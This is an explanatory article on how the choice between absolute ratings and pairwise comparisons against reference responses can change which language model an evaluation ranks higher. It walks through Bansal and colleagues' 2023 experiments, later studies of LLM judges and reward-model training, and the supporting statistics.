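# Comparison with a reference response or absolute scoring: how the evaluation protocol can change which language model looks better

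## Background: two ways to judge a language model's answers

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to a prompt, such as a question or an instruction. Most prompts have no single correct response, so researchers compare two models by collecting judgements of their responses. In the two main methods, a *judge*, who may be a person or another language model, either gives each response a number on its own or reads two responses side by side and chooses the better one. The form of the judge's answer is called the *feedback protocol*, and it can change which model is judged better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that each protocol tended to favour the model trained on the same kind of feedback.

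### Feedback in training and in evaluation

A newly built language model has learned to continue text, which is different from answering a request well. Aligning a model means adjusting it so that its responses are what people want, for example accurate, coherent and harmless. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. The model then writes several responses to each new instruction, judges give feedback on them, and the developers use that feedback to train the model to write the kind of response the judges liked.

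Researchers collect feedback again after training, when they give the model prompts that were not in its training data and judges assess its responses. This feedback can follow a different protocol from the one used in training. A developer can train a model on choices between pairs of responses and then report its average score on a seven-point scale, or do the reverse.

### One prompt, judged both ways

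Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" Response A is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one." Response B is "About eight minutes."

A *rating* is a number the judge gives a single response seen alone. The judge reads the prompt with response A and gives it a 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. On another occasion, the judge reads the prompt with response B and also gives it a 6, since it is short and usable. A *comparison* is a choice of the better of two responses seen together, sometimes with a tie allowed. Here the judge would probably choose A, because it covers both kinds of yolk and B's omission is obvious when the two are side by side. The ratings imply a tie and the comparison a win for A, although neither judgment is careless. Papers also call ratings absolute or pointwise scores, and comparisons pairwise preferences or rankings.

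To rate a response, a judge needs a standard to measure it against. In Bansal and colleagues' instructions, a 1 means the response is useless or even harmful, and a 7 means the judge cannot think of a way to improve it. This scale is workable for a recipe for a boiled egg but much harder to apply to a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare, where few people could say what separates a 4 from a 5. Choosing between two such poems is easier, but the choice doesn't show how much better one is. Some evaluations recover part of that information by letting the judge mark a win as clear or slight.

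Comparisons also take more work. Five responses to one prompt need five ratings but ten comparisons, or twenty if the judge sees every pair in both orders. Researchers often use both orders because a language model's verdict may depend on which response comes first. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) counted a win only if the judge chose the same response both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

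That paper also helped establish language models as judges. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. A language model can also give finer ratings than a person who has to pick a whole number. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores from 1 to 7, weighting each by the probability that the judge model assigned to it. A judge model that puts 60% on a 6 and 40% on a 5 gives a rating of 5.6.

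### Win rates and the meanings of "reference"

One verdict concerns one prompt. To describe a whole model, researchers often choose a fixed opponent, the *reference model*, and collect its answer to every prompt. Each of these answers is a *reference response*, and the model under test competes against it. The tested model earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its *win rate* is the average over all prompts. For a model with five wins, two ties and three losses on ten prompts, the calculation is:

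```
wins and losses:  5 × 1 + 3 × 0   = 5
ties:             2 × 0.5         = 1
win rate:         (5 + 1) / 10    = 60%
```

A win rate of 50% puts the model level with the reference model.

Ratings can produce a win rate too. The judge rates the model's response and, separately, the reference response, and the higher number wins. Bansal and colleagues computed their rating-based results in this way. The conversion discards the size of the gap: a 7 against a 2 earns one point, and so does a 6 against a 5. In the egg example, with B as the reference response, A earns half a point from the ratings and a full point from the comparison. Both protocols can therefore involve a reference response and end in the same kind of percentage. What separates them is whether the judge sees the two answers together. (A hybrid also exists, in which the judge sees both and gives a number to each.)

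The word "reference" can also mean a *gold answer*, which evaluators take as correct and show to the judge as an aid. The judge does not evaluate this answer but can consult it when rating one response or comparing two. Gold answers are most clearly useful in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. When they had GPT-4 first solve each problem independently and put its solution into the judging prompt as the gold answer, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

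A leaderboard can compare every model with the same reference model to reduce the number of comparisons, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 models, which form 231 pairs. Only 21 of those pairs include any one chosen opponent, which the paper calls the anchor. Such a leaderboard does not compare the other models with each other directly, so it ranks them by how each performed against the anchor.

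### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry model

Training requires many more verdicts than judges can give, so developers fit a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and one response and outputs a number predicting how good the response is. They can then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. A simpler method is *best-of-n*, which samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

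How developers fit the reward model depends on the type of feedback. Ratings give every response a target score. Bansal and colleagues rescaled the ratings from 1–7 to 0–1 and trained the reward model to minimise the squared difference between its output and the rescaled rating. If the rescaled rating is 0.8 and the output is 0.6, the penalty is 0.2 squared, or 0.04.

Comparisons supply no such target, only the information that one response beat another. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical formula from 1952. It assigns each competitor a hidden quality and makes the probability of a win depend on the difference between two qualities. If A has quality *a* and B has quality *b*, then

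P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

This is the logistic function of *a* − *b*. Equal qualities give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the qualities that make the observed choices most probable.

For a reward model, the competitors are responses to the same prompt, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the judge chose. A prediction of 73% for that response gives a penalty of 0.31, and a prediction of 27% gives 1.31. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties before this step because the method needs a winner to learn from. The formula uses only differences in quality, so adding ten to every quality changes no prediction. A score of 3 from a comparison-trained reward model therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, while a score from a ratings-trained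 reward model still corresponds to a point on the judge's original scale.

Both kinds of reward model nevertheless score one response at a time. For example, Arena, a company that ranks AI models by public vote, trained a reward model on millions of comparisons, but the model scores each response separately. Arena converts the difference between two scores into a win probability. It uses these probabilities in place of human votes to estimate where a new model will rank before enough people have voted on it, so a reward model can be used for evaluation as well as training.

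### Which evaluations use which protocol

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions. A language model compares each response with a reference response, and the result is a win rate. In the original version, described in Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, the reference responses came from Davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope now uses reference responses from GPT-4 Turbo, with a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the default judge.

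Arena-Hard uses the same method with harder prompts. In its first version, which had 500 prompts, GPT-4 compared each answer with one from a fixed GPT-4 baseline and gave a verdict on a five-level scale (Stanford AIMS Lab, *Arena-Hard-Auto*). Version 2.0 has 500 hard questions from real users, many about software and mathematics, and 250 creative writing prompts. The developer bzantium (2026) added this version to the NeMo Skills toolkit, with OpenAI's o3-mini as both the reference model and the judge by default.

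Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, also relies on comparisons but has no fixed reference model. A visitor asks two anonymous models a question and votes for the better response before learning their names. The site was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. Its users had cast more than 82 million votes by the end of June 2026, according to Arena (2026). The ranking comes from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which treats each language model as one competitor with a single quality score. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that the text leaderboard still worked this way in May, when the company added corrections for two biases in the votes, and that new models were still being added in October.

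Arena has moved away from comparisons for agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signals from individual sessions, such as whether the user marks a task as a success and whether praise outnumbers complaints. Other signals come from the agent's software environment, such as commands that fail or calls to tools that do not exist. Arena contrasts this method with the "pairwise votes" of its earlier leaderboards. These signals are not ratings on a fixed scale, but like ratings, each concerns one system's work without comparing it to another's.

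MT-Bench is the best-known evaluation based on ratings. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each response out of 10. A model's result is the average of its 160 scores. Zheng and colleagues also ran the benchmark with comparisons, but chose single scores for the headline figure because they are simpler and cheaper to scale up. They warned that such scores can miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. In 2023, GPT-4 gave its own responses an average of 8.99, which left little room at the top of the scale for stronger models. Researchers still use MT-Bench to study judge models, as Tripathi and colleagues did in 2025.

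All of these procedures rank models, and readers tend to take the top model as the best. Suppose the same judge assesses models X and Y on the same prompts, and comparisons rank X first while ratings rank Y first. Is the better model X, whose answers the judge picks more often when it sees both, or Y, whose answers get higher ratings when the judge sees each one alone?

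## How often ratings and comparisons of the same answers disagree

Two models can swap places in a ranking when ratings and comparisons disagree about individual answers. Bansal and colleagues measured how often such disagreements happen. They gave about 5,200 instructions to Alpaca-7B, a small model based on Meta's LLaMA, and sampled five responses to each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7 and, in separate queries, compared them in pairs. This produced both ratings and a direct comparison for 42,000 pairs.

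The researchers recruited 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge 500 of the pairs. Thirteen rated single responses, and the other 13 compared pairs. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the verdicts of three of them. The workers and GPT-3.5 received the same guidelines, which asked them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgement.

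To compare the protocols, the researchers converted each pair of ratings into a win for one answer or a tie. A pair is consistent if this result exactly matches the comparison, so a tie matches only another tie. Any mismatch counts as *feedback inconsistency*.

The workers and GPT-3.5 produced ties in different ways. The workers could press a third button, "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". GPT-3.5 had to pick a winner, so the researchers recorded a tie when its pick changed with the order of the responses. Its ties therefore include cases with no clear preference and cases where it favored a response for being first or second.

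### The results for GPT-3.5 and for crowd workers

Each cell below is a percentage of all pairs. The rows show the comparison's verdict, and the columns show the verdict that the ratings imply. Some totals are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs:

| Comparison | Ratings: tie | Ratings: response 1 | Ratings: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 27.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 47.1 |
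| Response 1 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 26.5 |
| Response 2 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 26.4 |
| Total | 57.4 | 21.6 | 21.0 | 100 |

Crowd workers, 500 pairs:

| Comparison | Ratings: tie | Ratings: response 1 | Ratings: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 13.3 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 30.9 |
| Response 1 | 12.4 | 13.1 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| Response 2 | 15.1 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 37.1 |
| Total | 40.8 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 100 |

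Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58.0% of pairs when GPT-3.5 judged the answers and 59.4% when the workers did, hence the paper's headline figure of about 60%.

In most of these disagreements, one protocol produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened on 49.1% of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 45.0% for the workers. The protocols produced opposite winners on only 8.9% and 14.2% of pairs, respectively.

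The many ties in the ratings come from how judges used the scale. About 80% of the responses got more than 4 out of 7. GPT-3.5 gave most of them a 5 or a 6 and fewer than 5% a 7, so two responses to the same instruction often got the same score. The workers gave many more 7s, which also produces ties because 7 is the highest possible score.

Outright contradictions are rarer partly because they require a winner under both protocols. Among pairs that had two such winners, they differed in about 38% of cases for GPT-3.5 (8.9 out of 23.2) and 34% for the workers (14.2 out of 41.5), compared with the 50% expected by chance. So even when both protocols produced a winner, the ratings only moderately helped predict which response would win the comparison.

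### Agreement by chance and agreement between people

Ratings and comparisons would sometimes agree by chance even if they were unrelated, and the totals in the tables let us calculate how often. The workers' ratings tied on 40.8% of pairs and their comparisons on 30.9%, so both would tie by chance on 12.6% of pairs (0.408 × 0.309). The same calculation gives 9.3% for both favoring response 1 and 11.1% for both favoring response 2. Total chance agreement is therefore 33.0%, compared with an observed 40.6%. For GPT-3.5, chance agreement is 38.3% and observed agreement was 42.0%.

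Ties account for almost none of the agreement above chance. Both protocols gave a tie on 13.3% of the pairs judged by workers, compared with the 12.6% expected by chance, and on 27.7% of the pairs judged by GPT-3.5, compared with 27.0%. A tie in the ratings therefore barely helped predict whether the same pair would tie in a comparison.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how well workers agree when they all use comparisons. They checked one worker's comparison against the majority verdict of three others, giving a full point for a match and half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. The same rule applied to the workers' table gives 40.6 plus half of 45.0, or 63.1%. By this measure, switching protocols caused no more disagreement than switching workers.

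There are two reasons to doubt that reading. The table compares combined verdicts with each other, and these should be steadier than one person's choice, so agreement should be higher there if the protocols measure the same thing. Giving half credit for ties is also lenient, since unrelated verdicts would score 56% on the workers' table.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) uses a measure that keeps the half credit but corrects for chance. It subtracts the chance score from the observed score and divides by the largest possible improvement on chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. By this measure, the workers' ratings and comparisons in the 2023 experiment agreed at only 0.16, and GPT-3.5's at 0.08. Casu and colleagues also had five annotators judge 120 pairs of answers from six recent models, and the annotators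 averaged 0.34 when each was scored against the other four. This suggests that changing the protocol adds disagreement, although the two studies used different answers and different people.

Even in that newer study, in 63% of the cases where verdicts differed, one person called a tie and the other picked an answer. So people doing the same task often disagree about whether to call a tie.

The human result is also harder to interpret because different workers gave the ratings and the comparisons, and people have different judging habits. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected both kinds of verdict from experts on aesthetic quality. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. Among those who made comparisons, one never called a tie and another did so 25.7% of the time. Such differences between the two groups of workers could account for some of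 their 59.4% inconsistency. GPT-3.5 doesn't have this problem because the same model gave both kinds of verdict, and its inconsistency was almost the same.

### Checks on the 60% figure

When Bansal and colleagues redrew which three of the four workers to combine, the human result changed little, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. They also tested language models as judges. Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 54% of pairs for a later version of GPT-3.5 and on 50% for GPT-4, the stronger judge, each with a margin of error of about four points.

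In a hybrid protocol, annotators saw both responses and rated each from 1 to 7. If the disagreement came only from converting ratings into choices, these ratings should have matched those given to single responses. Instead, the two sets of ratings implied different verdicts on 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing the responses together seems to change the verdict even when annotators give numerical ratings both times, perhaps because they then attend to different qualities. But nobody collected the single-response ratings twice, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from inconsistency in those ratings.

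That control matters because many of the differences were small. Where the workers' ratings favoured one response, the average gap was 1.58 points if the comparison gave the same result and 1.28 if it gave the opposite one. For GPT-3.5, the average gaps were 1.22 and 1.12. GPT-3.5 rated in whole numbers, so the smallest possible gap was one point, and an average of 1.12 means that at least 88% of the gaps were exactly that. Workers differed from each other by about as much, with a typical difference of 1.08 points between one worker's rating and the rounded average of three others.

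The comparisons also suggest that the two methods disagree more often on close pairs. Bansal and colleagues counted +1 for each worker who chose response 1, −1 for each who chose response 2 and 0 for a tie, so a low score means that the workers were split or saw little difference. The score averaged 0.50 on consistent pairs and 0.36 on inconsistent ones. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models that judged the relevance of search results. Depending on the model, swapping the order of the two passages changed the result in 24% to 45% of comparisons, and this happened more often when the passages were closer in relevance.

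### Newer judges and finer scales

GPT-5, a much newer judge than GPT-3.5, has produced the same pattern. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had it judge 7,000 pairs of answers, once by scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two side by side. The scores tied on 59.8% of pairs and the comparisons on only 3.9%, so on at least 55.9% of pairs the scores tied but the comparison produced a winner. By the strict count of 2023, GPT-5 was about as inconsistent as GPT-3.5. Ties remained common despite the longer scale because GPT-5 used only about 20 of the scale's values.

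Landesberg could also check whether the comparisons were right, because the dataset included a quality label for each answer. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the labels favoured one answer. The comparison named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy rose from 66.3% where the labels were closest to 94.1% where they were furthest apart. The labels are only a stand-in for quality, and some of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which makes the choice easy. Still, GPT-5 could clearly detect a difference between many answers whose scores tied.

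If ratings lose information through rounding, finer ratings should recover some of it. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a method based on this idea. The paper calls the share of inconsistent pairs the *conflict ratio*. Like Bansal and colleagues, it counts a pair as inconsistent when one protocol gives a tie and the other picks a winner. With ordinary ratings from 1 to 5, the conflict ratio was 23.32% for the open model Llama-3.1-70B and 27.95% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

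Their method first asks the judge for a score on a 100-point scale. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and takes the same kind of probability-weighted average that Tripathi and colleagues used. Finally, it shrinks the result back to the original scale.

An example on the five-point scale shows what the averaging does. Suppose the judge puts 62% on a 3 and 38% on a 4 for answer A, and 90% on a 3 and 10% on a 4 for answer B. The most likely rating is 3 for both, which is a tie. The weighted averages differ:

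```
A:  0.62 × 3 + 0.38 × 4 = 3.38
B:  0.90 × 3 + 0.10 × 4 = 3.10
```

The ratings, which had tied A and B, now favor A. If the comparison also chose A, the two methods no longer conflict. If it chose B, they now favor opposite answers, but the conflict ratio stays the same because the earlier tie already counted as a conflict.

For Llama-3.1-70B, averaging alone lowered the conflict ratio from 23.32% to 17.08%, the 100-point scale alone lowered it to 17.94%, and the two together lowered it to 14.89%. GPT-4o's ratio fell less, from 27.95% to 22.60%. Coarse ratings therefore explain a good part of the inconsistency in this test, but most of GPT-4o's conflicts remained.

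These percentages are not directly comparable with the 60% reported in 2023, because a conflict ratio depends on the answers as well as the judge. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and found a conflict ratio of 24.35%, less than half of what Bansal and colleagues found with a model of the same name. The prompts and scales differed, but the difference in answers probably matters more. Wang and colleagues used answers from both strong and weak models and balanced the set so that every rating level was equally common, whereas each pair in the earlier study came from a single model.

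Finer ratings can only reduce disagreement so far, because scores that never tie conflict with every comparison judged a tie. GPT-3.5 judged 47.1% of comparisons in the 2023 data to be ties, so ratings fine enough never to tie would have left its inconsistency at 47.1% or higher. Wang and colleagues therefore let users treat small score differences as ties. They also reduce ties in the comparisons by adding the judge's probabilities for each verdict across both orders of the answers and choosing the most likely verdict.

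Nor does breaking a tie guarantee that the right answer wins. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate pairs of answers for which GPT-4's preference was known. *Strict agreement* is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher rating, and *lenient agreement* also counts ties as correct. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of ties, and whatever lenient agreement leaves over is the share of contradictions. Two of the judges show how differently a longer scale can work:

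| Judge and scale | Preferred answer rated higher | Tie | Preferred answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

When Llama was the judge, the ten-point scale reduced the share of ties by 15.4 percentage points. Agreement with GPT-4 rose by 11.1 points and contradictions by 4.3, so the extra detail was mostly informative. When InternLM was the judge, ties fell by 35.2 points, but this decrease was split almost evenly between agreement and contradiction, which is no better than chance.

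One likely reason for the disagreement is that a judge's ratings vary randomly between runs. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge rate the same response ten times, with the usual randomness in the judge's output. Even the most stable judges gave their most frequent rating only 70–80% of the time, and others did so only 40–50% of the time.

### Clear winners between answers with nearly equal ratings

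Comparisons can also make the opposite error and pick a winner when the answers are about equally good. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested for this using 29 questions, each with two good answers, and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges. The judges compared each pair 50 times and rated each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The average ratings of the two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, yet both judges regularly picked winners when comparing them. Yagubyan calls this the *pairwise–pointwise gap* and argues that comparisons can turn a weak or non-existent preference into a confident verdict.

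The repeated comparisons give partial support. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. On 15 of the questions the figure was 23.6%, so a single comparison on one of them would be weak evidence. On the other 14 it was only 2.9%. A judge that picks the same answer almost every time is not choosing by chance. It may be responding to a real difference in quality or to a consistent bias.

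The small gaps in ratings are also weaker evidence that the answers were equal than they seem. Both sets of answers averaged above 9 out of 10, so the scale had little room left to separate them. Yagubyan tested whether one set scored higher across all 29 questions, which doesn't show whether the answers to a particular question differed. Repeated ratings of one answer varied by about 0.6 points, so the difference between two averages of 50 ratings has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 is three times that, too large to dismiss as noise, but a single rating of each answer would usually not have revealed it.

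Landesberg's results are similar, since most of GPT-5's choices between answers with tied scores matched the labels. When two answers have equal ratings, a judge's choice between them is often right, but it doesn't show how small the difference is. Yagubyan's study is also small. Its two judges come from the same company, and its pairs were chosen to be close.

### Why disagreements on close pairs can still matter

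Disagreement between the protocols may not matter for ranking models if it occurs mainly on close pairs. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue similarly about judges that contradict themselves or disagree with people in comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a text that is better by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time, so a loss is hardly surprising and barely affects the fitted qualities. If the text is better by 3, it wins about 95% of the time, and a loss is strong evidence that the judge has made a mistake. In general, reversing a verdict changes its log-probability under the model by exactly the difference in quality.

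Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human choices on 60% of pairs but erred on different pairs. Judges that erred on close pairs recovered the human ranking much better than judges that erred on distant pairs.

They then had six language models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, and checked the resulting rankings against human ones. On the readability pairs, the smallest Gemma model gave the same verdict after the two texts were swapped only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across all judges and both sets of texts, the accuracy of the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs, but only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

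This is good evidence that an overall rate of inconsistency says little about how well a judge ranks, and it is a fair warning against reading too much into the 60%. But Brocai and Becker studied only comparisons, and they expect noise on close pairs to do little harm because it averages out. A difference between protocols need not average out. Suppose models X and Y answer 1,000 prompts. On 400 of them one answer is clearly better, and each model wins 200. On the other 600 the answers are close, and comparisons favour X's style slightly, giving it 55% of those prompts, while ratings favour Y's style by the same margin:

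```
X's win rate, comparisons:  (200 + 330) / 1000 = 53%
X's win rate, ratings:      (200 + 270) / 1000 = 47%
```

X ranks first under one protocol and second under the other, even though the protocols disagree only on close pairs. Such a reversal is most likely when the models are closely matched, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more in that case.

In best-of-n, a reward model chooses among responses from one language model. These are often close in quality, like the Alpaca responses on which the two protocols frequently disagreed. If one reward model is trained on ratings and another on comparisons, even a slight difference in their scoring can lead them to choose different responses for many prompts.

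## The experiment that found the reversal

Bansal and colleagues used best-of-n to test whether disagreements about single answers carry over to whole models. They fitted one reward model to GPT-3.5's ratings and another to its comparisons. Each reward model then chose responses from the same small language model, and judges evaluated the chosen responses under both protocols. The responses tended to do better under the protocol used to train the reward model that chose them, so the ranking of the models changed with the protocol. Bansal and colleagues call this *evaluation inconsistency*.

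### Two reward models from one judge's feedback

About 4,000 of the training instructions came from Dolly, a collection of prompts and responses written by people; 1,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions, a set of language-processing tasks; and 252 from Self-Instruct, a set written by experts. GPT-3.5 judged Alpaca-7B's responses to these instructions, producing 24,600 ratings at a cost of $150 and 46,500 comparisons at a cost of $600. Both reward models learned only from GPT-3.5's judgements because there were too few human judgements to train on.

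In the main experiment, both reward models were copies of Alpaca-7B adapted with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. They differ in the loss, the penalty that training tries to make small. For ratings, let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the reward model's output for response *y* to prompt *x*, and let *a* be GPT-3.5's rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared error:

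```
ratings loss = average of [ σ(f(x, y)) − a ]²

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))
```

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so that the output and the rating are on the same scale.

For comparisons, let *g* be the reward model's output, *y*₁ the response GPT-3.5 chose and *y*₂ the one it rejected. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the choices under the Bradley-Terry model:

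```
comparison loss = average of −log σ( g(x, y₁) − g(x, y₂) )
```

These formulas train the reward model to do different things. Suppose GPT-3.5 gives a 6 to every answer to an easy prompt and a 3 to every answer to a hard one. The ratings loss pushes the reward model to give high scores on the first prompt and low scores on the second. The comparison loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't train the model to tell which prompt is easier. Best-of-n also compares only answers to the same prompt, so the comparison loss trains the model for exactly that task, while the ratings loss also trains it to recognise prompts that tend to get good answers.

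If ties were as common as in the consistency analysis (47.1%), dropping them left about 24,600 usable comparisons, about as many as there were ratings. The researchers trained on 70% of each kind of feedback, used the rest to decide when to stop training, and repeated the process with three random seeds.

### Best-of-64 and two win rates against the same reference

For each new prompt, Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses. The ratings-trained and comparison-trained reward models each selected the response they scored highest, and the baseline was a random pick from the 64. All three "models" in the main experiment are therefore the same language model with different rules for choosing a response. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that one reward model uses a scale from 0 to 1 and the other has no fixed scale.

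The 553 new prompts came from AlpacaEval. Of these, 188 are from the Open Assistant project, 156 from Koala, 129 from a helpfulness test by the AI company Anthropic and 80 from Vicuna. The researchers left out 252 AlpacaEval prompts, the same number as the Self-Instruct prompts they had already used in training. Leaving out training prompts keeps the test prompts new to the reward models.

The reference responses were the DaVinci-003 answers that AlpacaEval supplies. Both protocols produced a win rate against these answers, but they differed in whether the judge saw the two answers together.

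Both results involve a reference response, but the paper's abstract can give the impression that only the comparison does, because it contrasts the comparison with a score on a seven-point scale. The rating-based result is also a win rate, not an average rating. A model rated five points above the reference on one prompt and one point below it on two others has a win rate of one third, although its average rating is higher than the reference's.

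### The human verdict

Crowd workers evaluated all three models, with one worker for each rating or comparison. Under comparison, the base model's win rate was 33.9%, the ratings-trained model's was 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's was 45.1%. For ratings, the paper's text gives the gains over the base model:

| Model | Gain under comparison | Gain under rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings-trained | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
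| Comparison-trained | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Both reward models helped under both protocols. But a developer who evaluated only with comparisons would conclude that training on comparisons helps twice as much as training on ratings, while one who evaluated only with ratings would see almost no difference, with the ratings-trained model slightly ahead.

The ratings-trained model's lead of 0.7 points is worth about four wins in 553 prompts. Each prompt contributes 0, 0.5 or 1 to the win rate, so the standard deviation per prompt is at most 0.5. The margin of error follows from that:

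```
standard error of one win rate:   0.5 / √553   = 2.1 points
95% margin of error:              1.96 × 2.1   = about 4 points
```

If the two models' results are independent, the margin of error for the gap between them is about 5.9 points, so a gap of 0.7 points is indistinguishable from a tie. Confirming a lead that small would take about 39,000 prompts, under the same assumption.

The comparison-trained model's lead under comparison was 5.9 points, at the edge of the margin of error. The true margin of error is probably smaller, because the two models answered the same prompts and were compared with the same reference answers. A prompt on which DaVinci-003 did badly would tend to help both models, and this shared effect cancels out in the difference between their win rates. So the human evaluation gives fairly good evidence that people who compared answers preferred the comparison-trained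 model, but it does not show that people who rated answers preferred the ratings-trained one.

### Variants with GPT-3.5 as the judge

GPT-3.5 also evaluated the responses in the main experiment and produced a similar pattern. Bansal and colleagues then changed parts of the pipeline to see whether the effect depended on those parts.

One variant replaced Alpaca with RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller model that processes text but does not generate it, as the starting point for both reward models. Under rating, the ratings-trained model had a higher win rate than the comparison-trained model, 47.7% to 42.0%. Under comparison, the order reversed, with 43.9% for the ratings-trained model and 47.3% for the comparison-trained model.

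The researchers also tested whether the difference came from the loss functions. They turned the ratings into choices and trained a RoBERTa reward model on them with the comparison loss, discarding more than half of the pairs because their ratings tied. The resulting model won 46% under rating and 45% under comparison, while the model trained on real comparisons won 42.0% and 47.3%. The order still depended on the protocol even though both reward models had used the same loss, so most of the effect seems to come from the verdicts rather than the loss functions.

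The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which changes the language model itself. They took 5,000 instructions from Alpaca's training data, had the model generate 64 responses to each, and used each reward model to select the best. They then trained one copy of Alpaca-7B on each set of selected responses and sampled a single response per test prompt. Under comparison, the original model had a win rate of 36.9%, the copy trained on the ratings-based selections 42.0%, and the other copy 43.3%. Under rating, the win rates were 41.9%, 44.0% and 43.0%, in the same order.

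The table below restates these results as leads, where a lead is the comparison-trained model's win rate minus the ratings-trained model's, in percentage points. The *interaction* is the lead under comparison minus the lead under rating, and it would be zero if the protocol made no difference.

| Experiment | Judge | Lead under comparison | Lead under rating | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Humans | +5.9 | −0.7 | 6.6 |
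| RoBERTa reward models | GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −5.7 | 9.1 |
| RoBERTa, ratings turned into choices | GPT-3.5 | +2.3 | −4.0 | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the selected responses | GPT-3.5 | +1.3 | −1.0 | 2.3 |
| Open Assistant prompts only | Probably GPT-3.5 | +5.9 | −3.5 | 9.4 |
| Vicuna prompts only | Probably GPT-3.5 | +5.7 | −6.2 | 11.9 |
| Anthropic prompts only | Probably GPT-3.5 | +3.7 | −0.2 | 3.9 |

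The last three rows split one evaluation by prompt set and leave out Koala. The paper does not name the judge for this split, but the win rates are too high to match the human totals. The ratings-trained model's average would fall to 39.2% only if it won about 20% of the time on the Koala prompts.

### How strong the effect is

An interaction combines four win rates, so its margin of error is larger than that of a single lead. With 553 prompts and independent results, the margin is about 8.3 points. The interaction of 9.1 points in the RoBERTa variant exceeds even this cautious margin, but the human interaction of 6.6 does not. If the two models' results on a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 5.9 points, and the human interaction slightly exceeds it. The fine-tuning result is well within both margins.

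The results for the separate prompt sets are much noisier. With 80 Vicuna prompts, a single win rate has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the Vicuna interaction, the largest in the table, is also one of the least certain. Weighting the three sets by size gives a lead of 5.1 points under comparison, a deficit of 3.0 under rating and an interaction of 8.1.

All seven rows point the same way, which is more convincing than any one of them, but they are not independent. All the reward models learned from the same GPT-3.5 feedback, and the three prompt sets are parts of one evaluation. The two RoBERTa rows also share a comparison-trained model, so an accident in that model's training would affect both.

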